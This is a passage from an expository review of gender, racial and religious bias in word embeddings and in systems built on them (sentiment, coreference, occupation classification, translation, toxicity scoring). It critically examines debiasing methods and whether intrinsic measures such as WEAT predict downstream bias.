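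In Dwyer and colleagues' study, debiasing usually weakened or removed the stereotypes that a WEAT found, although the link between age and responsibility grew stronger in SBERT and GPT-2. They also trained a classifier that labels a word by its five nearest neighbours. It recovered words' former leanings with more than 77 percent accuracy for every trait in every embedding, and with 92 percent accuracy for gender in GloVe. Gonen and Goldberg's main finding therefore also applies to traits other than gender.

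Another line of work avoids separate directions for each group by using the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes in terms of warmth and competence. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses directions for these two qualities to debias combinations of race and gender in word2vec, GloVe and NumberBatch vectors. It builds more than 1,600 combined identities by adding or joining the vectors of a gender word and a race word, then compares three ways of removing warmth and competence, one of them partial.

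Kocadag and colleagues evaluated how well the vectors kept their structure, not whether stereotypes remained. One score compares how the identities ranked by closeness to warmth and competence words before and after debiasing. It was about 0.998 or higher for all the combined identities, which they interpret as a sign that the vectors kept their meaning. But it could equally mean that the stereotypes survived, since a group that ranked as cold before debiasing would still rank as cold.

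Kocadag and colleagues also tested the debiased vectors on analogies. For combined identities, the vectors completed about 11 percent correctly in GloVe and 3 percent in word2vec. Without results for the same vectors before debiasing, it is impossible to tell how much accuracy was lost. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test any application, and they recommend combining their method with fairness checks on the task itself.

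### Whether to change the vectors at all

One objection to removing the associations is that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should change society instead. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that software should at least not amplify existing biases, and that less biased software might help society a little. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether to correct the vectors or the programs that use them.

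One advantage of correcting the vectors is that a single corrected file could serve every program that loads it. Some harms also occur without a later decision that could be corrected instead, as when a search tool shows users a list of related words. Kenna cites an argument by Blodgett and colleagues that such harms matter in themselves, not only because they affect later tasks. Gonen and Goldberg think bias should be removed during training, but they don't trust the methods they tested to produce gender-neutral vectors.

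The case for correcting the decision is that the right correction depends on the task. A medical program may need the association between ovarian cancer and female patients, while a program that ranks applicants for surgical jobs does not need their gender. The proof by He and colleagues supports this view, because a method can't balance keeping the information a task needs against hiding a trait unless the task is known. The publisher of a general-purpose embedding file can't know every task in advance.

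Ravfogel and colleagues apply the correction inside a neural network. They train the network as usual, remove gender from the numbers that reach its last layer, and retrain only that layer. Because the last layer is linear, it can't use any remaining gender information that only a non-linear classifier could read. This approach requires training examples labelled by gender, and the researchers warn that it may fail if the people the network later assesses differ from those in the examples.

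Dwyer and colleagues also favour assessing bias in each application and whether it is likely to cause practical harm. This is the stronger position for programs that make decisions about people, because developers can directly compare a program's errors for women and men, while no existing test can show that a set of word vectors is neutral.

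## How systems built on embeddings take over the associations

A program that takes word vectors as input can pick up an association between a group and a trait even if its training examples never mention the group. A sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, is the simplest example.

### How an unlabelled word gets a sentiment score

Many sentiment classifiers use logistic regression. The developer takes a list of words that people have labelled positive or negative and looks up their vectors. Training then finds a list of weights w, one for each number in a vector, so that

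probability that a word is positive = σ(w·x)

is high for the positive words and low for the negative ones. Here x is the word's vector, and σ is the function that word2vec also uses to turn a dot product into a probability.

Suppose training starts with every weight at zero. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the classifier initially gives every word a 0.5 probability of being positive. With a step size of 1, the first step adds half of each positive word's vector to the weights and subtracts half of each negative word's vector. For the four labelled words below (the vectors are invented), this gives w = (2, −1).

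| Word | Label | Vector | w·x | Probability of being positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | positive | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| superb | positive | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| illegal | negative | (0, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| awful | negative | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Italian | none | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Mexican | none | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The classifier classifies "Mexican" as negative because the word's vector is close to the vector for "illegal", with a cosine similarity of 0.95. "Italian" is equally close to "delicious". Every label is reasonable and none concerns a nationality, so the difference comes entirely from the vectors. A developer who checked the classifier on the labelled words would find no errors.

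Robyn Speer, who develops ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, used word vectors to analyse restaurant reviews. Her system ranked Mexican restaurants lower than others, although neither the star ratings nor the text of the reviews justified it. She explained on the ConceptNet blog in April 2017 that "Mexican" and "illegal" often appear together on web pages about immigration, so the system had learned that the two words are similar.

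### Speer's demonstration with public files

In July 2017 Speer built such a classifier as a warning to other developers, and published the code in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. She used the GloVe 42B vectors and a standard list of positive and negative words, and kept back a tenth of the words for testing. The classifier labelled 95 percent of the test words correctly.

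Each word's score is the logarithm of the odds that it is positive, so a word with a score above zero is more likely to be positive than not. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
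| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Averaging makes the differences between the names look smaller than they are. The sentences about Emily and Shaniqua share three of their four words, so a gap of 2.70 between the sentences means a gap of 10.8 between the names. That is about the same as the gap between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0).

Speer then scored 160 names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim people, 153 of which had vectors. The F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 13.0, whereas it would be about 1 if the groups did not differ. The groups accounted for 21 percent of the variation in scores, so names within a group also differed a good deal, enough that "Mohammed" scored higher than "Hank".

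Word frequency may explain part of the gap, because the list of Black names includes the 18 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had dropped as too rare, and most of these must have had vectors in Speer's file. But whatever the cause, the classifier gives Shaniqua a low score, and a developer who used the classifier would pass that score on.

Adding 800 neutral words to the training list made little difference, so Speer tried other vectors instead:

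| Vectors | Accuracy on test words | F-statistic for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe 42B | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| NumberBatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

NumberBatch is her own embedding, and she had debiased it by extending Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to ethnicity and religion. For gender, she could use crowd workers' judgements of which associations to remove. She had no such data for the other groups, so she reduced the correlation between words for the groups and words for positive and negative things. Her test measures nearly the same correlation, so NumberBatch had an advantage on it. The remaining differences between the groups were still statistically significant (p = 0.01).

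Speer concludes from the higher accuracy that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The comparison can't establish this, because NumberBatch also contains knowledge from ConceptNet, which may have raised the accuracy. Her measurement of the debiasing step alone is better evidence. Debiasing lowered the vectors' performance on tests of word similarity by about 1 percent, which was less than the margin of error.

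### Words for nationalities and religions

Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned the same kind of classifier into a measure called relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB). They trained it on labelled sentiment words and recorded the probability it gave each nationality or religion of being negative. They then divided each probability by the total, which gives shares p₁ to pₜ for t groups, and calculated

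RNSB = p₁ log(t × p₁) + … + pₜ log(t × pₜ)

The result is zero if all the groups have the same share.

| Words | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Religions | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

RNSB measures how unevenly the classifier treats groups, but not whether it treats any of them as negative. If it gives three religions negative-sentiment probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, RNSB is 0.15. RNSB is also 0.15 for probabilities of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, although the classifier would then classify all three religions as positive. The ranking of the embedding files also depends on which words are tested. GloVe looks much worse than word2vec here, but slightly better in Speer's test with names.

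Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Word Embeddings*, studied how a classifier takes over associations from German text. They trained GloVe on German Wikipedia and on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main parties, then trained a linear sentiment classifier on the vectors. They tested the classifier on typical first names from nine populations, including German, Turkish, Polish, French and Arabic ones. A name has no sentiment of its own, so its score should be zero, but the classifier gave German names positive scores and foreign names negative ones.

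Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues compared two corrections. The first removed the direction from bad to good from the vectors of words that should be neutral. The second left the vectors unchanged and rotated the classifier's flat boundary so that it was at right angles to that direction. Correcting the classifier reduced the bias much more, because a classifier trained on corrected vectors still learned associations that the correction had missed. Gonen and Goldberg had found the same weakness in vectors debiased for gender.

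### Fixed vectors, adjusted vectors and biased labels

In these experiments the vectors stayed fixed while the classifier learned its weights. Many neural networks instead use a downloaded embedding as a starting point and adjust the vectors during training. In logistic regression, one labelled example would change a word's vector like this:

new x = x + η × (y − σ(w·x)) × w

Here y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and η is the step size. For simplicity, the weights stay at (2, −1). With a positive label and a step size of 0.5, the vector for "Mexican" from the toy example moves from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.12, 1.19), and its probability of being positive rises from 0.38 to 0.74.

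Adjustment changes only the vectors of words that appear in the labelled examples. If "Guatemalan" started with the same vector as "Mexican" but never appeared in the examples, its vector would not change, and with these weights its probability would remain 0.38. Adjustment can therefore correct the associations of common words while rare words and names keep the associations they had in the downloaded file.

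Unfair labels bias the same formula against a group. If reviewers marked Mexican restaurants down unfairly, training would push "Mexican" further towards the negative side. Labels can create a bias even without pre-trained vectors, since a classifier that only counts words will learn to associate "Mexican" with bad reviews.

Systems that detect abusive language have both problems. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) started its networks from word2vec vectors and tried three remedies: debiased vectors, training examples with male and female words swapped, and training first on a larger, less biased data set. The paper attributes most of the bias to unbalanced labels and small data sets, not to the vectors.

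Biased vectors can help a system detect sexist comments. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise such comments on the Facebook pages of German political parties, and the networks did better when their vectors contained biases similar to those in the comments. The best network started with vectors trained on sexist comments and adjusted them freely during training. It correctly classified 92 percent of the comments whose words all had vectors.

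### More than 200 sentiment systems

The classifiers described so far were built to expose a problem. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) instead tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition on an ordinary task. The systems predicted from tweets how strong an emotion was or how positive the writer felt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

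Kiritchenko and Mohammad created 8,640 sentences by filling 11 templates, such as "The conversation with … was heartbreaking", with names, phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother", and emotion words. The teams ran their systems on these sentences without knowing their purpose. For race, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score for 20 African American names with the average for 20 European American names in 144 versions of the sentences. The table counts the systems that consistently gave one group higher scores, after a correction for the large number of tests.

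| What the system predicts | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positive feeling | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy. Gender differences were less uniform. Of the 36 systems that predicted positive feeling, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women and nine to sentences about men. For fear, more systems gave higher scores to sentences about men.

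Among systems with a significant bias, the average difference was small, at most 0.03 for gender and about 0.01 for race. But the largest gap between two sentences that differed only in gender was 0.34, which could easily change a decision. Most systems without a significant difference also predicted emotions poorly, and noisy predictions make a consistent bias harder to detect, so these systems were not necessarily fairer.

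Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not separate the causes, because the teams combined pre-trained vectors with sentiment word lists, neural networks trained on other tweets and the competition's labelled tweets. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad's own baseline system used no embedding and learned only from the words in the labelled tweets. Its scores for the two groups of names differed by less than 0.002, and it gave the slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores to European American names, the opposite of the usual stereotype. The labelled tweets therefore don't seem to be the source of the racial pattern.

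A likely reason is that many of the names were rare or absent in the tweets. A system that only counts words has no information about a name missing from its training data, while a system with pre-trained vectors scores the name by the words with similar vectors. This fits the mechanism in Speer's demonstration, although the networks trained on other tweets could have learned the pattern too.

Word vectors can also make a system's predictions erratic without pushing them in one direction. *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (2020) adapted a test from *Text Embeddings Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, by Packer, Mitchell and colleagues at Google (2018). The 2020 paper added a name or a word for a group to the end of film reviews and measured how the predicted sentiment changed in 15 trained networks. The added words didn't shift the predictions consistently in either direction,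 but they caused large swings with GloVe and word2vec vectors. An average over many reviews would hide these swings, although each one affects the score of a particular review.

### Linking pronouns to people

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The carpenter thanked the receptionist because she had found the keys", "she" refers to the receptionist, and so would "he" if it replaced "she". A system that relies on stereotypes is more likely to get the sentence right with "she" than with "he".

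For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Zhao, Wang and colleagues wrote WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences of this kind about 40 occupations. They used US employment statistics to decide which pronoun was stereotypical for each job. They tested a neural system that used GloVe vectors and then changed one thing at a time. The scores below are F1 scores for sentences in which only the meaning shows whom the pronoun refers to. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of correct links that the system finds with the share of its links that are correct.

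| Version of the neural system | Pronoun fits the stereotype | Pronoun goes against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Placeholders instead of names in the training text | 73.5 | 51.2 | 22.3 |
| Placeholders and debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 |
| Placeholders and gender-swapped copies of the training text | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| All three changes | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

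(The paper gives the second gap as 21.3, which doesn't match its own scores.)

This experiment comes closest to isolating the embedding's contribution. Changing the vectors removed 65 percent of the gap left after the names were removed, and changing the training text removed 74 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be separate shares. A plausible explanation is that the two sources work together. In the training text, more than 80 percent of the people and other entities that a gendered pronoun refers to are male, and male mentions are more than twice as likely as female mentions to include a job title. The system can learn from this text to rely on gender, and the vectors supply the gender associated with each job title.

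Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether the debiased vectors came from the same GloVe file, so a change of file could account for part of the improvement. But other comparisons also suggest that debiasing the vectors reduces the system's bias. In their paper on GN-GloVe, the embedding that confines gender to one number, Zhao and colleagues compared it with ordinary and hard-debiased GloVe on this task and found that it reduced the bias. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) reports that hard-debiased GloVe and swapped training text together cut the gap from 29 to 2.1 points, even though the system also used contextual vectors that weren't debiased.

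Coreference systems can be biased even without embeddings. The most biased system in the WinoBias study followed hand-written rules and had a gap of 39.2 points. A third system learned from hand-designed features and got its gender information from a list of how often each noun is treated as male or female in web news. After the researchers replaced the names, its gap was 9.1 points, and the gap fell to 0.2 once they also balanced the male and female counts in the list.

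*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), a separate paper with the same main title, reached a similar result with 720 sentences called Winogender. Each sentence mentions one person by occupation and one other person, and crowd workers agreed with the intended answer about whom the pronoun refers to 95 percent of the time. Changing "he" to "she" changed the answer in 68 percent of pairs for a rule-based system, 28 percent for a statistical one and 13 percent for a neural one. Pre-trained vectors could have been a source of bias only in the neural system, whose answers changed least often.

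The same study shows how a system can exaggerate a difference. In the United States, 38.5 percent of managers were women, but only 5.2 percent of mentions of "manager" in the web news list were female. None of the three systems linked a female pronoun to "manager". Because a system has to choose one answer for each sentence, it can choose the majority gender every time, even though the data include exceptions.

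Both collections consist of deliberately difficult sentences. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary text, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, because ordinary text usually offers other clues. *WinoPron* (2024) criticises Rudinger and colleagues' analysis for treating different grammatical forms of a pronoun as equivalent and for considering only "he" and "she". It also points out that a system may answer wrongly because it can't do the task rather than because it is biased.

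Replacing static vectors with contextual ones doesn't necessarily reduce bias. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) found that a coreference system using ELMo, an early contextual model, was more accurate on ordinary text than one using GloVe but showed stronger gender bias on the WinoBias benchmark.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested a task closer to recruitment. They collected 397,340 short biographies from Common Crawl, covering 28 occupations from professor to rapper. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. A recruiter might use such a classifier to find candidates online.

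For each occupation, they measured the share of women and the share of men whose job the classifier identified correctly. The difference between the two shares is the gender gap, and it can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and the classifier correctly identifies 60 percent of the women and 75 percent of the men (invented figures). A recruiter using it would see 120 female and 600 male surgeons, so women would fall from 20 percent of all surgeons to 17 percent of those the recruiter sees.

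De-Arteaga and colleagues compared three ways of representing a biography: a record of which words it contains, the average of its words' fastText vectors, and a neural network that starts from the fastText vectors. They repeated the test after deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The table shows how closely the gender gap in each occupation followed the share of women in it.

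| Representation | Correlation with names and pronouns | Correlation without them |
|---|---|---|
| Record of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average fastText vector | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The record of words contains no pre-trained vectors, yet its correlations are almost the same as the other two. The pattern must therefore come largely from the biographies themselves. Women and men in the same job may describe different work or education, and words such as "husband" weren't deleted. A correlation doesn't show how large the gaps are, so the vectors could still widen them. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found that debiasing the vectors can make the classifier's bias worse on this task, so it isn't a reliable fix.

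### Translation

Some languages, such as Hungarian, use one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program that translates into English often has to choose a gender. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) shows Google Translate choosing "he" for a scholar, an engineer and a chief executive, and "she" for a nurse, a baker and a wedding organiser. The paper cites research on word embeddings as a reason to suspect bias, but it examines only the program's output. A translation program can also learn these choices directly from the translated texts in its training data, so the output doesn't show how much the embedding contributed.

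*How to keep text private?* (2022), a review, reports that Font and Costa-jussà compared ordinary GloVe, GN-GloVe and hard-debiased GloVe as input to the same type of neural network in their own translation system. According to the review, debiasing didn't make the translations worse. A developer worried about biased vectors could therefore replace them with little loss in quality, however much the vectors contribute to the system's bias.

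### The search engine that ranks John above Mary

The best-known example of harm from an embedding is hypothetical. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined someone searching for a computer science doctoral student at a particular university, where the students' web pages are identical except for their names. A search engine could use word vectors to identify "graduate research assistant" as relevant. But the vectors also place computing terms closer to men's names than to women's, so the engine would rank John's page above Mary's.

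The argument is sound but limited, because a name's effect on a page's score can be small. Suppose the engine scores each page by the average cosine between the search terms and the page's 200 words, and "John" has a cosine 0.10 higher than "Mary". If the pages are otherwise identical, their scores differ by only 0.0005. That is enough to rank all the Johns above all the Marys, but one or two extra relevant words on Mary's page would outweigh it. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't test a working search engine, and real ones also use other information, such as links and clicks.

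### Deployed products

None of these studies traces documented harm in a deployed product to a public embedding. The case that seemed closest was Perspective, a service from an offshoot of Google that rates how "toxic" a comment is. In August 2017 Speer typed in her own test sentences and reported the scores in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017):

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
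|---|---|
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% |
| Hello, my name is Shaniqua | 21% |
| Let's go get Italian food | 9% |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 29% |
| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% |
| Islam is a major world religion | 66% |

Speer assumed that Perspective was built on word2vec. In April 2018, after contact with the team behind it, she corrected the post to say that Perspective "does not literally build on word2vec", although she maintained that it had learned the same biases. The team blamed the high scores for names like DeShawn on how Perspective handled words outside its vocabulary. That explanation doesn't cover "Mexican" or "Islam", which are common words. The scores are good evidence that Perspective was biased, but a similar pattern of scores doesn't show where the bias came from, since a system could learn the same associations from comments labelled as toxic.

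The evidence that companies use such vectors is stronger than the evidence that the vectors have harmed anyone. Speer's company, Luminoso, builds a version of NumberBatch into its text-analysis products. According to the psychiatric study mentioned earlier, recruitment tools often use GloVe and word2vec, but the study didn't examine any tool's decisions.

Tracing a harm to an embedding requires replacing the vectors inside the product, leaving everything else unchanged and comparing the decisions. Zhao and colleagues could do this because the coreference system and its training text were available to researchers. Usually only the operator of a commercial product can make this comparison, and the people the product affects rarely know which embedding it uses. The lack of a harm traced to an embedding is therefore weak evidence that no harm has occurred.

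## Whether bias in an embedding predicts bias in a system

Many researchers test only the vectors, because running a WEAT takes seconds, while swapping the vectors inside a working system and comparing its decisions takes a lot of effort. WEAT is an intrinsic measure, which examines the vectors themselves. An extrinsic measure examines what a downstream system does, for example by comparing its error rates for women and men. Researchers who use an intrinsic measure in place of an extrinsic one assume that a system becomes fairer when its vectors get a lower score.

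Bolukbasi and colleagues assumed that bias in an embedding predicts bias in a system when they wrote that applications could use their debiased vectors "without amplifying gender bias". They had tested the vectors on analogies and occupations, but not in an application. Researchers first used WEAT to show that text contains the associations psychologists find in people, and only later to evaluate debiasing. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences, but they knew of no research that had confirmed the assumption. There was already reason to doubt it, since vectors that do well on tests of analogy and similarity don't reliably improve the programs that use them.

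### Hundreds of systems with altered vectors

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained skip-gram and fastText embeddings, made more biased and less biased versions of them, and built a system on each version. They then checked whether the WEAT effect size correlated with the system's bias across hundreds of trained models.

They altered the vectors in two ways. First, they deleted sentences before training, removing at most 5 percent of the text. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and deleting ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. Second, they adjusted finished vectors with an algorithm called Attract-Repel. To reduce bias, it moves "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper"; to increase bias, it does the opposite. They avoided hard debiasing because they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing what a system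 does, since it leaves a word's neighbours much as they were.

One system linked pronouns to people in English. It used vectors trained on Wikipedia and was tested on the WinoBias sentences. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, using vectors trained on tweets. For English, the researchers labelled 10,000 test tweets by hand according to whether they targeted men, women or neither. For Spanish, they examined hate speech against women and against migrants. They measured bias as a gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's detections that are correct) or in recall (the share of real cases that it finds).

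| System and type of bias | Correlation with WEAT, word2vec | Correlation with WEAT, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate, positive | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate, negative, for precision only |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in limited conditions | Positive for recall in one condition |

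The "none overall" result for English hate speech combines two opposite trends. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the recall gap when the vectors were altered with Attract-Repel, and a moderate negative one when they were altered by deleting sentences. Results also differed between the unaltered vectors on the same tweets and labels. With fastText, the detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

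The Spanish results are the weakest part of the study, because they use fewer data points and new word lists. The migrant test relied on people's names, which are rare on Twitter because users mostly refer to each other by account name. But the English results alone show that a lower WEAT score doesn't guarantee a fairer system. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, though they still consider it a good tool for social scientists who study texts.

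### Word lists that match the task

The standard WEATs on gender cover careers, mathematics and science. These topics may have little to do with a system's error in linking "she" to the receptionist instead of the carpenter. Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that such mismatches explained the missing correlations between bias in embeddings and bias in systems, so in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* they repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the tasks.

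For coreference, they used the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words that were unusually common in hateful or harmless tweets, and in tweets associated with each group. They also tested for racial bias by comparing tweets that a language model classified as white or African American English. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, across 45 versions of the vectors and both algorithms.

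| Bias in the system | WEAT with words from the task | WEAT with standard words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

WEAT predicts bias in coreference well when its word lists match the job titles in WinoBias, even for fastText. However, Katô and Miyao used expanded versions of the same lists to choose which word vectors to alter. In the matched condition, they altered the vectors for the job titles that WinoBias tests, which was bound to affect both scores. In the other condition, they altered the vectors for words about mathematics, science and careers, which may hardly have affected those job titles. The high correlations therefore show that altering the right vectors changes the system, but not that WEAT scores can be used to choose the fairer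 of two downloaded embedding files, which differ in many other ways.

When the WEAT effect size for the matching words was zero, which indicates no bias, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Katô and Miyao warn that developers could underestimate bias if they replace the WinoBias test with WEAT.

Matching the words made little difference for hate speech detection. If vectors place African American English close to hateful words, a detector that uses them should flag more tweets written in African American English. This would raise recall by catching more real abuse and lower precision by adding false alarms. F1 combines the two, so it might stay the same, but precision and recall didn't follow the expected pattern separately either. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without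 being hate speech, so a detector has to use the whole tweet, while WEAT tests only single words.

The choice of words or sentences matters for later language models too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with bias in several systems when both were calculated on the same data set. When the intrinsic measure was calculated on WinoBias sentences instead, it explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in the systems' bias.

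### When debiased vectors make a classifier worse

In the biography experiment by Prost and colleagues, the system became more biased even though the vectors became less so. They trained a neural network to predict people's occupations from their biographies, using fixed GloVe vectors. Their main measure was the gender gap that De-Arteaga and colleagues had used, averaged over the 28 occupations. They trained a second classifier to guess the person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography.

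| Input | Accuracy on occupations | Average gender gap | Accuracy of guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strongly debiased GloVe | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

The gap grew by almost a third after hard debiasing, even though the method gives every neutral word a gender score of zero and so leaves no bias by that measure. The likely reason is that about 95 percent of the words in a biography are neutral, and in ordinary GloVe their small, erratic gender scores obscure the few words that clearly state the person's gender. Setting those scores to zero makes "she" and "her" stand out, so the network can more easily tell women from men and learn which jobs go with each.

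Strong debiasing removes the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she", and gives both words in each gendered pair the same vector. Removing the direction from all words left a gap of 10.3 points, and merging the pairs left 8.0, so neither step was enough alone. Prost and colleagues give no error bars, so strong debiasing may not reduce the gap more than deleting gendered words does, but it lowers accuracy less.

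This remedy suits tasks that don't require gender information. A coreference system must use the fact that "she" refers to a woman, so it could not work properly with strongly debiased vectors. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary debiasing helped on that task. The same change to the vectors can therefore reduce bias in one system and increase it in another.

Training labels can also break the link between bias in an embedding and bias in a system. If annotators mistake harmless African American English for abuse, a hate-speech detector will learn the mistake whatever its vectors contain. Systems that adjust the vectors during training can move them away from the values that WEAT measured. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the vectors fixed, so such adjustment can't explain their results, and the link can fail even under simpler conditions than those in many real systems. FastText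 complicates this further because changing the text around one word also changes the vectors of other words that share part of its spelling.

### What harm a score stands for

A correlation between bias in an embedding and bias in a system matters only if someone has decided which behaviour of the system is harmful. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. About a third concerned word embeddings, more than twice the share of any other topic. The survey found that the papers' motivations were often vague and inconsistent, and that their measures matched those motivations poorly. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, and to pay attention to social hierarchies and the experience of the people affected.

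The objection applies directly to WEAT. Researchers could cite the same effect size of 1.5 for names and pleasant words in a study of lost job interviews, insulting search suggestions or the history of newspapers. To measure the harm in hiring, they would need to know how often a program rejects equally qualified applicants from each group. A historian could treat the association itself as the finding, whether or not any system uses the embedding. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* adds, in its summary of the survey, that papers on the same task use different notions of bias and so try to fix different things.

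Katô and Miyao responded by including a statement of harms in their paper. They write that a biased coreference system reinforces stereotypes and works poorly for people whose jobs don't fit them, and that a biased detector unfairly censors posts in African American English. They could not name a comparable harm for the intrinsic measures, and they say this undermines the measures' validity.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues responded to this problem by recommending direct tests of applications. They acknowledge that their own tests cover only unequal performance, not demeaning or misleading portrayals, so their results leave open whether WEAT is useful for assessing representational harm. Bias in the embedding could closely predict bias in a search tool that shows users a word's nearest neighbours, because the tool's output comes almost directly from the vectors.

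Another defence of association tests is that they can serve as an early warning, since nobody can list every harmful decision in advance. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, make this case for newer models. They add that a model with no knowledge of stereotypes could not recognise them. The defence is reasonable, but an early warning is useful only if high scores are followed by harmful behaviour more often than low scores are.

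### Association tests for language models

Contextual language models compute a word's vector from the surrounding text, so they have no single vector for "nurse" to use in a WEAT. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) describes how researchers adapted the tests. One version puts the words in simple sentences and compares the vectors for the whole sentences. Another compares only the vectors for the words themselves in those sentences.

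Other tests use the probabilities a model assigns to words. A researcher can give the model "… is a programmer" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the gap. Since "he" may be more likely whatever the job, the researcher also measures both probabilities with the job title blanked out. Suppose "he" and "she" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 with "programmer", and 0.5 and 0.25 without it. The score is log(0.6/0.5) − log(0.2/0.25), or 0.41, which is positive because the job title makes "he" more likely relative to "she". CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two widely used collections of test sentences, are instead used to check whether a model assigns higher probabilities to stereotypical sentences than to similar sentences without the stereotype.

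The evidence on whether these scores predict behaviour is also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that one variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the bias of five language models trained on the biography task, and that CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly, though five models are very few for a correlation. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), studies of models trained further for a task have found weak links, while some studies of prompted models and of summarisation have found stronger ones.

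Companies often don't release the vectors or probabilities of their chat models, so Bai and colleagues designed a test that needs only a prompt. It lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and asks the model to write one of two names, such as "Julia" or "Ben", beside each. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about family) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

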